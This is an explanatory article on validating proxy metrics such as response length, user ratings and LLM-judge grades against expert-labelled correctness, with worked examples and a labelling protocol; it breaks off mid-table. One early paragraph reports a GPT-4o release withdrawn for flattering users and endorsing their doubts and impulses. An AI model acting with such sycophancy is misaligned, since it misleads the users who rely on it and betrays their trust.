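# Validating proxy metrics for language model response quality against correctness

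## What a proxy metric is and what validating it means

A proxy metric, or proxy, is an easily obtained measurement that people use in place of the quantity they care about. Teams that run language-model products care, among other things, about whether the answers are correct, but checking usually takes a qualified person's time for every answer. So they measure things that take little effort to collect, such as how long a response is, how much it hedges, whether the user clicked thumbs up, or what grade another language model gives it. To validate a proxy, a team has experts check a sample of responses, then uses their verdicts to work out how closely the proxy tracks correctness and whether that is close enough for its intended use.

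A wrong answer can do well on such signals. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, describes a case from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors see two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. The winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer pointed out the difference in volume. Surge AI attributes the vote to how confident the winning answer looked. The company has a commercial interest in doubting free votes, but the error is easy to check, since the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

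That voter was probably about as careful as most people. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know where an answer came from rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, an experiment with 5,151 participants, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found that showing a chatbot's confidence or its sources had a small effect on how people perceived its answers, and that the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

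Teams keep using these signals mainly because of cost. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners building language-model products for *Results-Actionability Gap*, and describe human evaluation as expensive and hard to scale. The signals also carry some information. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The same post describes how proxies misled the company in April 2025. Automated evaluations of a new version of GPT-4o and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the numbers and released the model, then had to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The fault was sycophancy more than factual error, but a team that watches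 only ratings could miss a fall in correctness the same way.

Metrics are often used before they are validated. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool and found no formal evaluation in 45 of them. It lists proxy validation among the directions for future work.

### Terms

For now, a response is correct if what it states is right under a written rule, though such a rule is hard to write. An expert label is a qualified person's judgement of whether a response or a single claim is correct under that rule. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's responses. A composite score combines several observable features of a response, such as length, hedging and user rating, into one number.

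van der Maden and colleagues separate the construct (what one wants to know), the metric (a function that yields a number) and the criterion (the level that counts as good enough). Correctness is a construct, a composite score is a metric, and a pass mark on that score is a criterion. A team can pick a sensible pass mark for a score that has little to do with correctness, and no adjustment of the pass mark will repair that.

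### A running example

Later sections reuse the numbers in this invented example. A company gives every response from its assistant a composite score, then applies a threshold to get a flag of 1 for pass or 0 for fail. Experts label 400 responses drawn at random. A further 20,000 responses have only the flag, and 80% of them pass.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
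| Flag: pass | 264 | 64 | 328 |
| Flag: fail | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Total | 288 | 112 | 400 |

The assistant's accuracy on the labelled sample is 288/400, or 72%. Its pass rate is 328/400, or 82%, so a team that reported the pass rate as accuracy would overstate accuracy by 10 points. The pass rate is higher because 64 wrong responses pass and only 24 correct responses fail, a difference of 40 in 400. If the two errors had been equally common, the pass rate would have matched the accuracy, but the flag would still have misclassified many responses.

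Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that pass: 264/288 = 0.917. Specificity is the share of wrong responses that fail: 48/112 = 0.429. So the flag lets nearly all the correct responses through, and more than half of the wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these two numbers produce the pass rate:

pass rate = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

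Here that is 0.66 + 0.16 = 0.82. The formula also shows that the team cannot simply knock ten points off every future pass rate. If accuracy fell to 50% while sensitivity and specificity stayed put, the pass rate would be 74%, an overstatement of 24 points. Above a true accuracy of about 87% the bias changes sign and the pass rate comes out too low. (Solving the formula for accuracy gives a corrected estimate, which has its own section below.)

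The rate of agreement between the flag and the experts can be misleading. They agree on 312 of the 400 responses, or 78%, but passing every response would give 72%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that looked for rule violations in a set where only 8.3% of items had one. The judge with the higher plain agreement (0.90 against 0.85) caught 57% of the violations, while the other caught 76%. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it does not depend on how common each class is.

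AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Across all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, the correct response has the higher flag in 39% of pairs and the lower in 5%, and the other 56% tie because the flag has only two values. This gives an AUROC of 0.67, which for a two-valued flag always equals balanced accuracy. The 0.67 applies only to the flag, and the score behind it may well do better because it has more levels and fewer ties.

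Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. For two yes/no variables, it can be calculated from the table as (264 × 48 − 64 × 24) divided by the square root of 288 × 112 × 328 × 72, which is 0.40. Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* that this correlation should be the standard measure for yes/no classifiers, whereas Collot and colleagues reject agreement and correlation measures for choosing a judge. Their objection looks right for comparisons over time. If the assistant improved to 95% accuracy and the flag kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the correlation would drop from 0.40 to 0.25, even though the flag would be no worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

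All these figures come from a sample, and another 400 responses would have given slightly different ones. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over many repetitions, would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For the accuracy of 72%, the usual formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 400), or 4.4 points either way, so the interval is 67.6% to 76.4%. Specificity is much less certain, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.52, because it is calculated from only 112 wrong responses. These intervals account only for sampling error. The pass rate of the 20,000 unlabelled responses has a narrow interval of 79.4% to 80.6%, but this is an interval for the share of responses that pass, not the share that are correct. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) computed 95% intervals from raw judge scores in 50 repetitions of an experiment,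 and none contained the true value, which they based on a stronger model's scores.

Calibration maps each score to the share of responses with that score that experts judge correct. The flag has two values, so a pass maps to 264/328, or 0.80, and a fail maps to 24/72, or 0.33. Unlike the original "pass" or "fail", the calibrated score can be read as a share of correct responses. A well-calibrated score can still be uninformative. For this assistant, a score that gave every response 0.72, the overall share correct, would be well calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

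### Sorting responses, estimating accuracy and ranking systems

People use proxy metrics in three ways, and evidence that a proxy works for one use does not show that it works for the others. They sort individual responses, deciding which to show, which to send to an expert, or which of several drafts to keep. They estimate a system's accuracy. They also rank systems, such as an old and a new version of an assistant.

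To sort responses, a proxy must score correct ones above wrong ones. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes companies running AI agents that sort responses by an LLM judge's confidence score. Experts then review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. In the running example, experts who read only the 72 failing responses would find 48 errors and miss 64. The flag is a fair way to decide what to read first, but the responses that pass can't be assumed correct.

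Validation also has to test the comparison the proxy will be used to make. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference quality scores across 5,000 prompts. When the judge was used to pick the best of four responses to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The overall correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts generally got good responses. Within a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave both responses the same score in about 67% of pairs. Landesberg notes that a correlation across all prompts can still be appropriate for benchmarking whole models.

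To estimate accuracy, a team needs the average score to be right. Errors on single responses do no harm if they cancel out, but a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient biases the estimate. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, replacing one judge with another shifted the overall level of the scores but largely preserved the ranking of the systems. The reported pass rate would therefore have depended on which judge was used.

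Such a bias can leave the ranking of systems intact if it affects every system equally. Collot and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are the same for two systems, their pass rates differ by the true difference in correctness multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the flag in the running example, that factor is 0.345, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as about 3.5. The better system would still score higher, although a small sample could easily hide the difference.

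This is a strong condition. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank* that tests of judges on single responses count errors but ignore how those errors are distributed across systems, which a ranking depends on. If a rival assistant had an accuracy of 68% but its mistakes were so polished that the flag failed only a quarter of them, its pass rate would be 86% with sensitivity unchanged, and it would rank above the better assistant. Fiedler (2026) found a similar reversal in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two different judges put it about 12 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, and had especially low specificity on them.

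A proxy can also rank systems well even when it often misjudges individual comparisons. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems and compared the results with the human votes. All five judges agreed poorly with the votes on single comparisons, with a median kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance that runs up to 1) of 0.22. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, put the systems in nearly the same order as the human votes did (a rank correlation of 0.89). GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, had a rank correlation of 0.17. The human votes recorded which responses visitors liked, so these results don't show which judge is better at spotting errors.

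A high rank correlation also doesn't show by itself that a judge is accurate. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), a study of search engines, includes a baseline that keeps an initial set of human judgements and labels every other document irrelevant. Its agreement with the human labels was below chance (−0.34), yet its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports that some judges rank well only among systems within a particular range of capability, even when their overall correlation is high. A team choosing between two versions of its own assistant should therefore check how well the judge ranks systems that close in capability.

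The 400 labels in the running example are all for one assistant's responses. They are enough to measure how the flag sorts those responses and how far the assistant's pass rate is from its accuracy. They can't be used to determine whether the flag would treat another assistant's mistakes the same way, even with another thousand labels for the same assistant.

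## Defining correctness and collecting expert labels

The 400 expert labels in the running example depend on how correctness is defined. Two careful teams could label the same responses and report different accuracies if one fails a response for any false detail and the other fails it only for a wrong main answer. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would then differ too, even with the same assistant and flag. So a team needs a written rule for correctness before labeling starts.

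### What the rule has to settle

Many responses mix true and false statements. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 170 responses to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media and used a language model to split them into claims, about 11 per response. One response wrongly stated that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan, then gave a number to call. Labeling each claim can record this error without marking the rest of the response wrong, but a single label for the whole response requires a rule for combining the claim labels.

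Under the strictest rule, a response is incorrect if any of its claims is false. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being right, a one-claim response would pass 95% of the time and an 11-claim response 57%. This rule may suit medical advice, but it makes longer responses more likely to fail, even before any proxy is applied. A looser rule could count only claims that directly answer the question, which made up 25% of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' data. Because the composite score covers a whole response, the team needs a label for the whole response, which it can build from claim labels.

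Raters often disagree when they use graded scales. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages (notes that programmers attach to a code change), which six volunteers had scored from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score for how well a message captured the change on only 8.5% of messages, and the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on nearly half. Factual correctness should be less subjective, but a middle grade may not show whether an answer is wrong or only incomplete. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), an answer that leaves out part of the reference answer counts as partially supported even if everything in it is right. It is clearer to ask two yes/no questions: does the response state anything false, and does it cover what the user asked? Neither question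 measures how serious an error is, so a team that cares about severity should record it separately.

Refusals and vague answers need their own category. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 120k, then 115k is correct, 113k is incorrect and "around 100k" is not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) accepts an answer that mentions several candidates only if it commits to the right one. *Composition Collapse* (2026) is stricter and marks an answer incorrect if it gives only the year when the question requires the month and year.

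How a team counts refusals can change its conclusion. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 142 factual questions, asked once in full and once with the key detail removed (as in "Of which tribe was this chief?"). Removing the detail cut the share of correct answers from 59.9% to 31.8%. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases. Among the questions they tried to answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. If clarification requests and refusals counted as errors, the error rate across all questions would have risen from 40% to 68%, but this would penalise the models for asking, which is often the best reply when a key detail is missing.

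Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out that accuracy among attempted answers instead rewards hedging. A team should therefore report both the share of questions attempted and the accuracy on them.

The choice of questions also affects correctness scores. *MARO* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports, includes ten questions that the reports cannot answer. One system refused all ten and earned full credit for them, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run. Two other systems scored higher on the answerable questions and slightly lower over all 100, though the overall differences were well within sampling error.

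The running example has only two labels, so any refusal must have received one of them. If 20 of the 112 responses labelled wrong were refusals, accuracy among attempted answers would be 288/380, or 76%, instead of 72%.

### Who labels, and from what evidence

How much expertise a rater needs depends on the task. Anyone who reads carefully can compare an answer with a trusted reference, but without one the rater has to know the subject or be able to research it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts, attentive non-experts and crowd workers on text-labelling tasks. On texts that several language models labelled alike, experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. The non-experts did about as well, and the crowd workers much worse. On texts that the models labelled differently, agreement among experts fell to 60%. Qualified people disagree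 on some questions, and a later section explains how to use such disagreement to choose which responses to sample.

The evidence that raters are allowed to use also changes what a label means. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference answer is "Canberra", and the response correctly adds that Canberra is inland. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two rules for labeling such a response. Under reference faithfulness, it fails because the reference does not support the added detail. Under factual correctness, a response fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim, so this one passes. Faithfulness is the right rule for an assistant that must answer only from supplied documents, but a team that wants to know whether answers are true needs factual correctness.

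Niwa and colleagues tied each label to a date, because the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. They accepted evidence only from an approved list of sites, and excluded two fact-checking sites that might have given away a verdict. Their annotators found support for 929 claims and evidence against 250, but could not settle another 559. The share of correct claims is 79% if the unsettled ones are left out and 53% if they count as failures, so the rule for judging correctness also has to cover unsettled claims.

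### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement between two raters can mislead in the same way as agreement between the flag and the experts. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement that two raters would reach if each kept their own overall rate of "correct" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 0 when the raters' agreement equals chance agreement and 1 when they always agree. In the running example, the flag is one rater and the experts are the other. By chance, both would label a response correct in 0.82 × 0.72 = 0.590 of cases and wrong in 0.18 × 0.28 = 0.050, which total 0.641 when the unrounded values are added. They agree in 0.78 of cases, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.641)/(1 − 0.641), or 0.39.

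If two raters each call 95% of responses correct and agree on 92% of them, kappa is only 0.16, because they would agree on 90.5% by chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports high agreement with low kappa among three LLM judges in one category of labels.

A high kappa does not make the labels valid, because raters can agree on a mistake. In Sadi and colleagues' study, two raters both scored 120 of the factual replies and agreed on 92.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.853. Their rubric classed replies that only asked for clarification as "abstained", but both raters marked all 19 such replies in this set as incorrect, and these counted as agreement.

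The researchers then reviewed 468 factual replies that contained clarification or refusal language, with an AI assistant's help, and recoded 247 of them as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to questions with the key detail removed, a third of all replies to such questions. Together with four replies that hit the length limit and came back empty, the 247 account for every abstention in the final data, so the raters seem hardly to have used the category at all. A simple count of labels would have exposed the problem. (The study's findings on hedging come later.)

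LLM judges can make the same kind of mistake. Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers for factual correctness and a second person label 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.808 between the two. When prompted to judge faithfulness to a reference, GPT-5.4 wrongly marked 144 of one model's 300 answers as hallucinated and missed no real errors, for a kappa of 0.021. With a prompt based on factual correctness, its kappa rose to 0.619. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, and its kappa rose only from 0.693 to 0.706 on the same answers. Two judges that both applied the faithfulness rule could agree almost perfectly without measuring correctness.

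### Automatic checkers as ground truth

Expert labels are expensive, so many studies test proxies against an automatic correctness checker instead. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of a response matches a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, divides its length by the length of each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. If the reference is one word and an *n*-word response contains it, the score is 2/(1 + *n*). At the common pass mark of 0.3, a response longer than five words would then fail even if it is correct.

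This would matter less if the checker's errors were unrelated to the proxy. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the measured AUROC of a proxy is systematically wrong when a property of the response affects both the proxy and the checker's errors. Length can be such a property. Suppose that 200 responses are half short and half long, and that length is unrelated to correctness. The checker marks every wrong response as wrong, but it also marks 40 of the 60 correct long responses as wrong.

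| | Short | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Truly wrong | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Checker: correct | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Checker: wrong | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Now take a proxy that prefers short responses.

1. Measured against the truth, the proxy is useless. Half of the correct responses are short and so are half of the wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.
2. By the checker's labels, 75% of "correct" responses are short (60/80), but only 33% of "wrong" ones (40/120).
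3. In a random pair of one "correct" and one "wrong" response, the proxy prefers the "correct" one with probability 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 and the "wrong" one with probability 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.08. The remaining 0.42 are ties, which count half, so the measured AUROC is 0.71.

If the checker had instead failed 40 correct responses regardless of length, say 20 short and 20 long, the measured AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

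Random errors still pull a useful proxy's AUROC towards 0.5. Santilli and colleagues' formula for errors unrelated to the proxy simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *a* is the share of the checker's "correct" labels that are right, and *b* is the share of its "wrong" labels that are right. In the invented case, *a* is 1 and *b* is 80/120. A second proxy with a true AUROC of 0.70 and no relation to length would therefore have a measured AUROC of 0.63. The useless proxy would rank above the useful one, and more labels from the same checker would not correct the ranking.

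The same reversal appears in real comparisons. Santilli and colleagues tested eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, plus response length. Length competed well when ROUGE or a similar metric was used to label answers as correct, but came last when an LLM judge was used. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested whether perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's own word choices were, could detect wrong answers. On one model and question set, perplexity's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from an LLM judge. In another test, repeating sentences in the responses raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

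LLM judges are usually much better checkers than ROUGE. On 450 answers, Santilli and colleagues found kappas of 0.80 to 0.85 between their LLM judge and individual raters, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 between raters. ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.5 had a kappa of 0. But they told the raters to judge only whether an answer matched the reference, without using their own knowledge, so these figures don't show how well the judge detects a false detail that the reference doesn't mention. They also warn that the proxy and the checker are likely to share errors if both use the same language model. If a composite score includes an LLM judge's grade, that judge should not also supply the labels used to validate the score.

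### What claim-level checking costs

Niwa and colleagues paid a professional annotation company about $7.50 per claim for three independent checks, or $2.50 per check. Each check took about three minutes, with up to ten web pages already collected, and the whole job took 294 person-hours. At those rates, checking every claim once in 400 responses of similar length would take about 226 hours and cost about $11,300. Three checks per claim would cost about $33,900. Doctors or lawyers would probably charge more.

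To test the labels, two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims. Their labels and the original ones all matched on factuality for 94% of the claims, which is encouraging, but with so small a sample the 95% interval is roughly 84% to 98%. The annotators also worked from the passage behind the original label, so the test shows that people read the same evidence alike but not that they would have found the same evidence themselves.

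### A labelling protocol

The following protocol fits the 400 responses of the running example, and a team can scale it up or down.

1. Write the rule. It should cover false details, omissions, refusals, clarification requests, permitted sources and the date at which a claim must be true. Have two people try it on a few dozen real responses and add the cases they dispute as examples. Niwa and colleagues broadened their list of approved sites after a pilot of this kind.

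2. Hide the composite score, the flag, the user rating and any LLM judge's verdict from the raters, along with the name of the model. A rater who leans towards a visible score makes errors that follow the proxy, and its AUROC rises just as it did in the length example. Raters will still see how long and how confident a response is, so the rule should tell them to ignore both.

3. Have a second person independently label a random subset, perhaps 100 of the 400, and report raw agreement and kappa. *LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, double-labelled 15% of its 46,700 labels. With 300 double-labelled answers, Valjakka and colleagues had a 95% interval for kappa of 0.73 to 0.88. With 100, it would be about 1.7 times as wide.

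4. Give disagreements to a third qualified person, who also cannot see the proxy. Keep both original labels and a short reason for the decision, since a disagreement may mean that the rule is unclear or that the answer is open to dispute. Don't limit this review to cases where a rater disagrees with an automatic checker. *Composition Collapse* reviewed such cases with both verdicts in view, which can expose mistakes by either side but leaves the errors they share untouched.

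5. Audit the labels against the rule, including those on which the raters agreed. Count the labels for each kind of response first, because an empty "abstained" column is easy to spot. Then check a random sample in full. *LongBanana* audited 5,604 labels and corrected 3.34% of them, and each error prompted a check of related labels. If the audit finds a repeated mistake, relabel every response it could affect, then freeze the labels before anyone compares them with the composite score.

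## How length and formatting relate to correctness

Length is easy to measure, and once a team has finalized its expert labels, it can quickly check whether longer responses are correct more often. The result is easy to misread because longer responses tend to contain both more correct claims and more incorrect ones, and hard questions produce both longer responses and more mistakes. The correlation between length and correctness can therefore be positive or negative, depending on the task and on what the team counts as correct.

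### More right claims, but a smaller share

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, so differences between questions could not explain any change in accuracy. They split each response into claims and measured factual precision, the share of claims that an automatic checker found support for in Wikipedia or a Google search. In the biographies, precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

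Some of this fall may come from the checker, since checkers can have length biases too. In a test on 786 claims, some from weaker models, its verdicts differed from the majority of three human annotators 11% of the time, a higher rate than the error rate it found in GPT-4o's biographies. It also counted a claim as wrong if it found no support for it, and longer biographies probably include more obscure details, which are harder to look up even when they are true.

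Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes on the biographies. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones. To test this, they altered facts in the first sentence, such as a birth date, and had the model continue from there. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97% to 83%, but precision in the rest of the biography hardly changed (90.8% after the original sentence and 91.2% after the altered one). Errors clustered slightly, but only between neighbouring claims.

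The model might also do worse because it has more text to keep track of. One experiment tested this by asking for a section on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career, and varying the length of the first section. The career section had a precision of 92.5% when the early-life section was about 100 words long and 92.3% when it was about 400, so the extra text made almost no difference.

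The third possibility was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided between two topics. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each response covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. If the first 200 words on a topic are 88.3% right in either case, the next 200 would be only about 83.8% right. This fits the explanation well, although the experiment could not observe directly what the model knows, and GPT-4o was the only model in it. (How accuracy varies with a claim's position in a response comes later.)

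A lower share of right claims does not mean fewer of them. Suppose that a biography makes one claim for every 10 words, and take the precision figures from the experiment:

| | 100 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 50 |
| Share right | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Right claims | 9.5 | 45.3 |
| Wrong claims | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Chance of no wrong claims | 57% | 0.7% |

The longer biography has nearly five times as many right claims and almost nine times as many wrong ones. The last row assumes that errors are independent, but they probably concentrate in the biographies of obscure people, so more than 0.7% of the long biographies would be free of errors. Even so, most of the drop in that row comes from the number of claims. If precision had stayed at 94.5%, a 500-word biography would still have had only a 6% chance of containing no wrong claims, which is why the strictest labelling rule fails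 so many long responses.

A team can credit a response for its correct claims by measuring recall, the share of the facts needed for a good answer that appear in the response. Usually nobody can list all of those facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a workaround from earlier research, which is to choose a number *K* of correct claims that the user would want. Recall is then the number of correct claims divided by *K*, capped at 1, and F1@*K* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The short biography scores 0.97 with *K* = 5 but 0.63 with *K* = 20, while the long one scores 0.95 with both. Because the choice of *K* determines which biography scores higher, a team should base it on what its users need before seeing any results.

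*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead compared six models against lists of reference facts built from documents retrieved for each question. On a set of 200 general-knowledge prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per response and had the highest recall (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o mini made about 38 claims per response, yet its recall was almost as high (42.6%) and its precision was the highest of the six (38.6%). Precision was low because a claim counted against the model if the retrieved documents didn't mention it, even if it was true. The models also differ in what they know, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length, but it shows that a model can cover nearly as many facts with far fewer claims.

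### Reasoning length and question difficulty

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the length of that working is another possible proxy. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled 10 responses per question from two small reasoning models on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Wrong answers were longer in all four combinations of model and problem set. On MATH, one model used about 2,460 tokens (words or pieces of words) when it was right and 6,106 when it was wrong. The smallest gap was on GSM8K, at 667 tokens for right answers and 842 for wrong ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer on three sets of problems with a larger model, Qwen3-8B.

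It would be a mistake to conclude that long reasoning causes errors. Hard questions need more steps, and models get them wrong more often, so difficulty alone can make wrong answers longer. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder. In Su and colleagues' data, questions that a model always got right had the shortest responses on average, and those it always got wrong had the longest. The following invented numbers show how far this can distort a comparison:

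| | Short responses correct | Long responses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard questions | 8 of 20 (40%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| All questions | 80 of 100 (80%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Long responses do 5 points better than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but 25 points worse overall because most long responses are to hard questions.

Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty. Su and colleagues ranked the 10 responses to each question by length and averaged accuracy at each rank. Accuracy was highest for the shortest response in one of the four combinations, the second shortest in two and the fourth shortest in the other, and it declined towards the longest. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern. However, the researchers capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and a response cut off before its answer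 gets no credit. Wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many probably hit the limit.

Whether the confounding matters depends on how a team uses length. Long reasoning can help a team choose which responses experts should check first, whatever the reason for the length. When a team picks the best of several answers to one question, as in Landesberg's best-of-four test, only the relation between length and correctness within each question matters. To justify shortening a model's reasoning to improve accuracy, a team needs evidence that length itself lowers accuracy. Su and colleagues trained the models to prefer the shorter of two responses, regardless of which was correct. Average length fell by roughly 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without a large decline. If length had caused most of the errors, accuracy should have risen clearly, so long reasoning seems to be more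 a sign of errors than their main cause.

The relation between length and correctness can also be nonlinear. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared lengths within each question and grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions the model solved more than 75% or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked at a moderate length. The small differences are partly unavoidable, because accuracy can't vary much where nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong.

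The peak may also be partly an artefact. He and colleagues measured each length in standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the mean length of the correct responses to the same question. If a question has only three correct responses, none of them can be more than 1.5 standard deviations from their mean, but a wrong response can be any distance from it. Very short and very long responses would then look less accurate even if length were unrelated to correctness. Measuring from the mean of all the responses to a question avoids this.

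The pattern also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave four reasoning models 150 competition maths problems three times each and divided each model's 450 responses into ten equal bands by length.

| Model | Accuracy, shortest band | Accuracy, best band | Accuracy, longest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 93% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 91% | 24% |
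| QwQ-32B | 84% | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 100% | 84% |

With 45 responses in a band, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about ±12 points. The rise in accuracy from the shortest band to the best one could therefore be mostly chance, but the sharp drop in the longest band for DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B is too large for that. Because the bands mix easy and hard problems, the figures show how well length predicts errors across questions, not how length affects the correctness of an answer. A very long response is a strong sign of an error from DeepSeek-R1 but a much weaker one from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, so a length threshold that works for one model may be useless for another.

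### Style control in rankings from votes

Length and formatting also affect proxies that come from people's preferences. Sites such as LMArena turn votes between pairs of answers into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Two equally strong models each win half the time. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the differences in style between the two answers to this formula:

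P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + *γ* × style difference))

Fitting the model to the votes gives both the strengths and the coefficient *γ*. Each feature, such as length or the number of headers, has its own *γ*. Li and colleagues divided the difference in each feature by the two answers' total, so that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. Length had by far the largest coefficient. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena has used this method, called style control, for its default ranking since May 2025.

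*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) may be the largest published analysis of this kind with a full set of style features. It uses 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner, across 116 models, from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government where users compare two anonymous models. For each vote, it reconstructs the text the user had seen by then and excludes any later turns. The table shows how the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) change when each feature is one standard deviation higher, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

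| Feature | Formatting features only | With length and language features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
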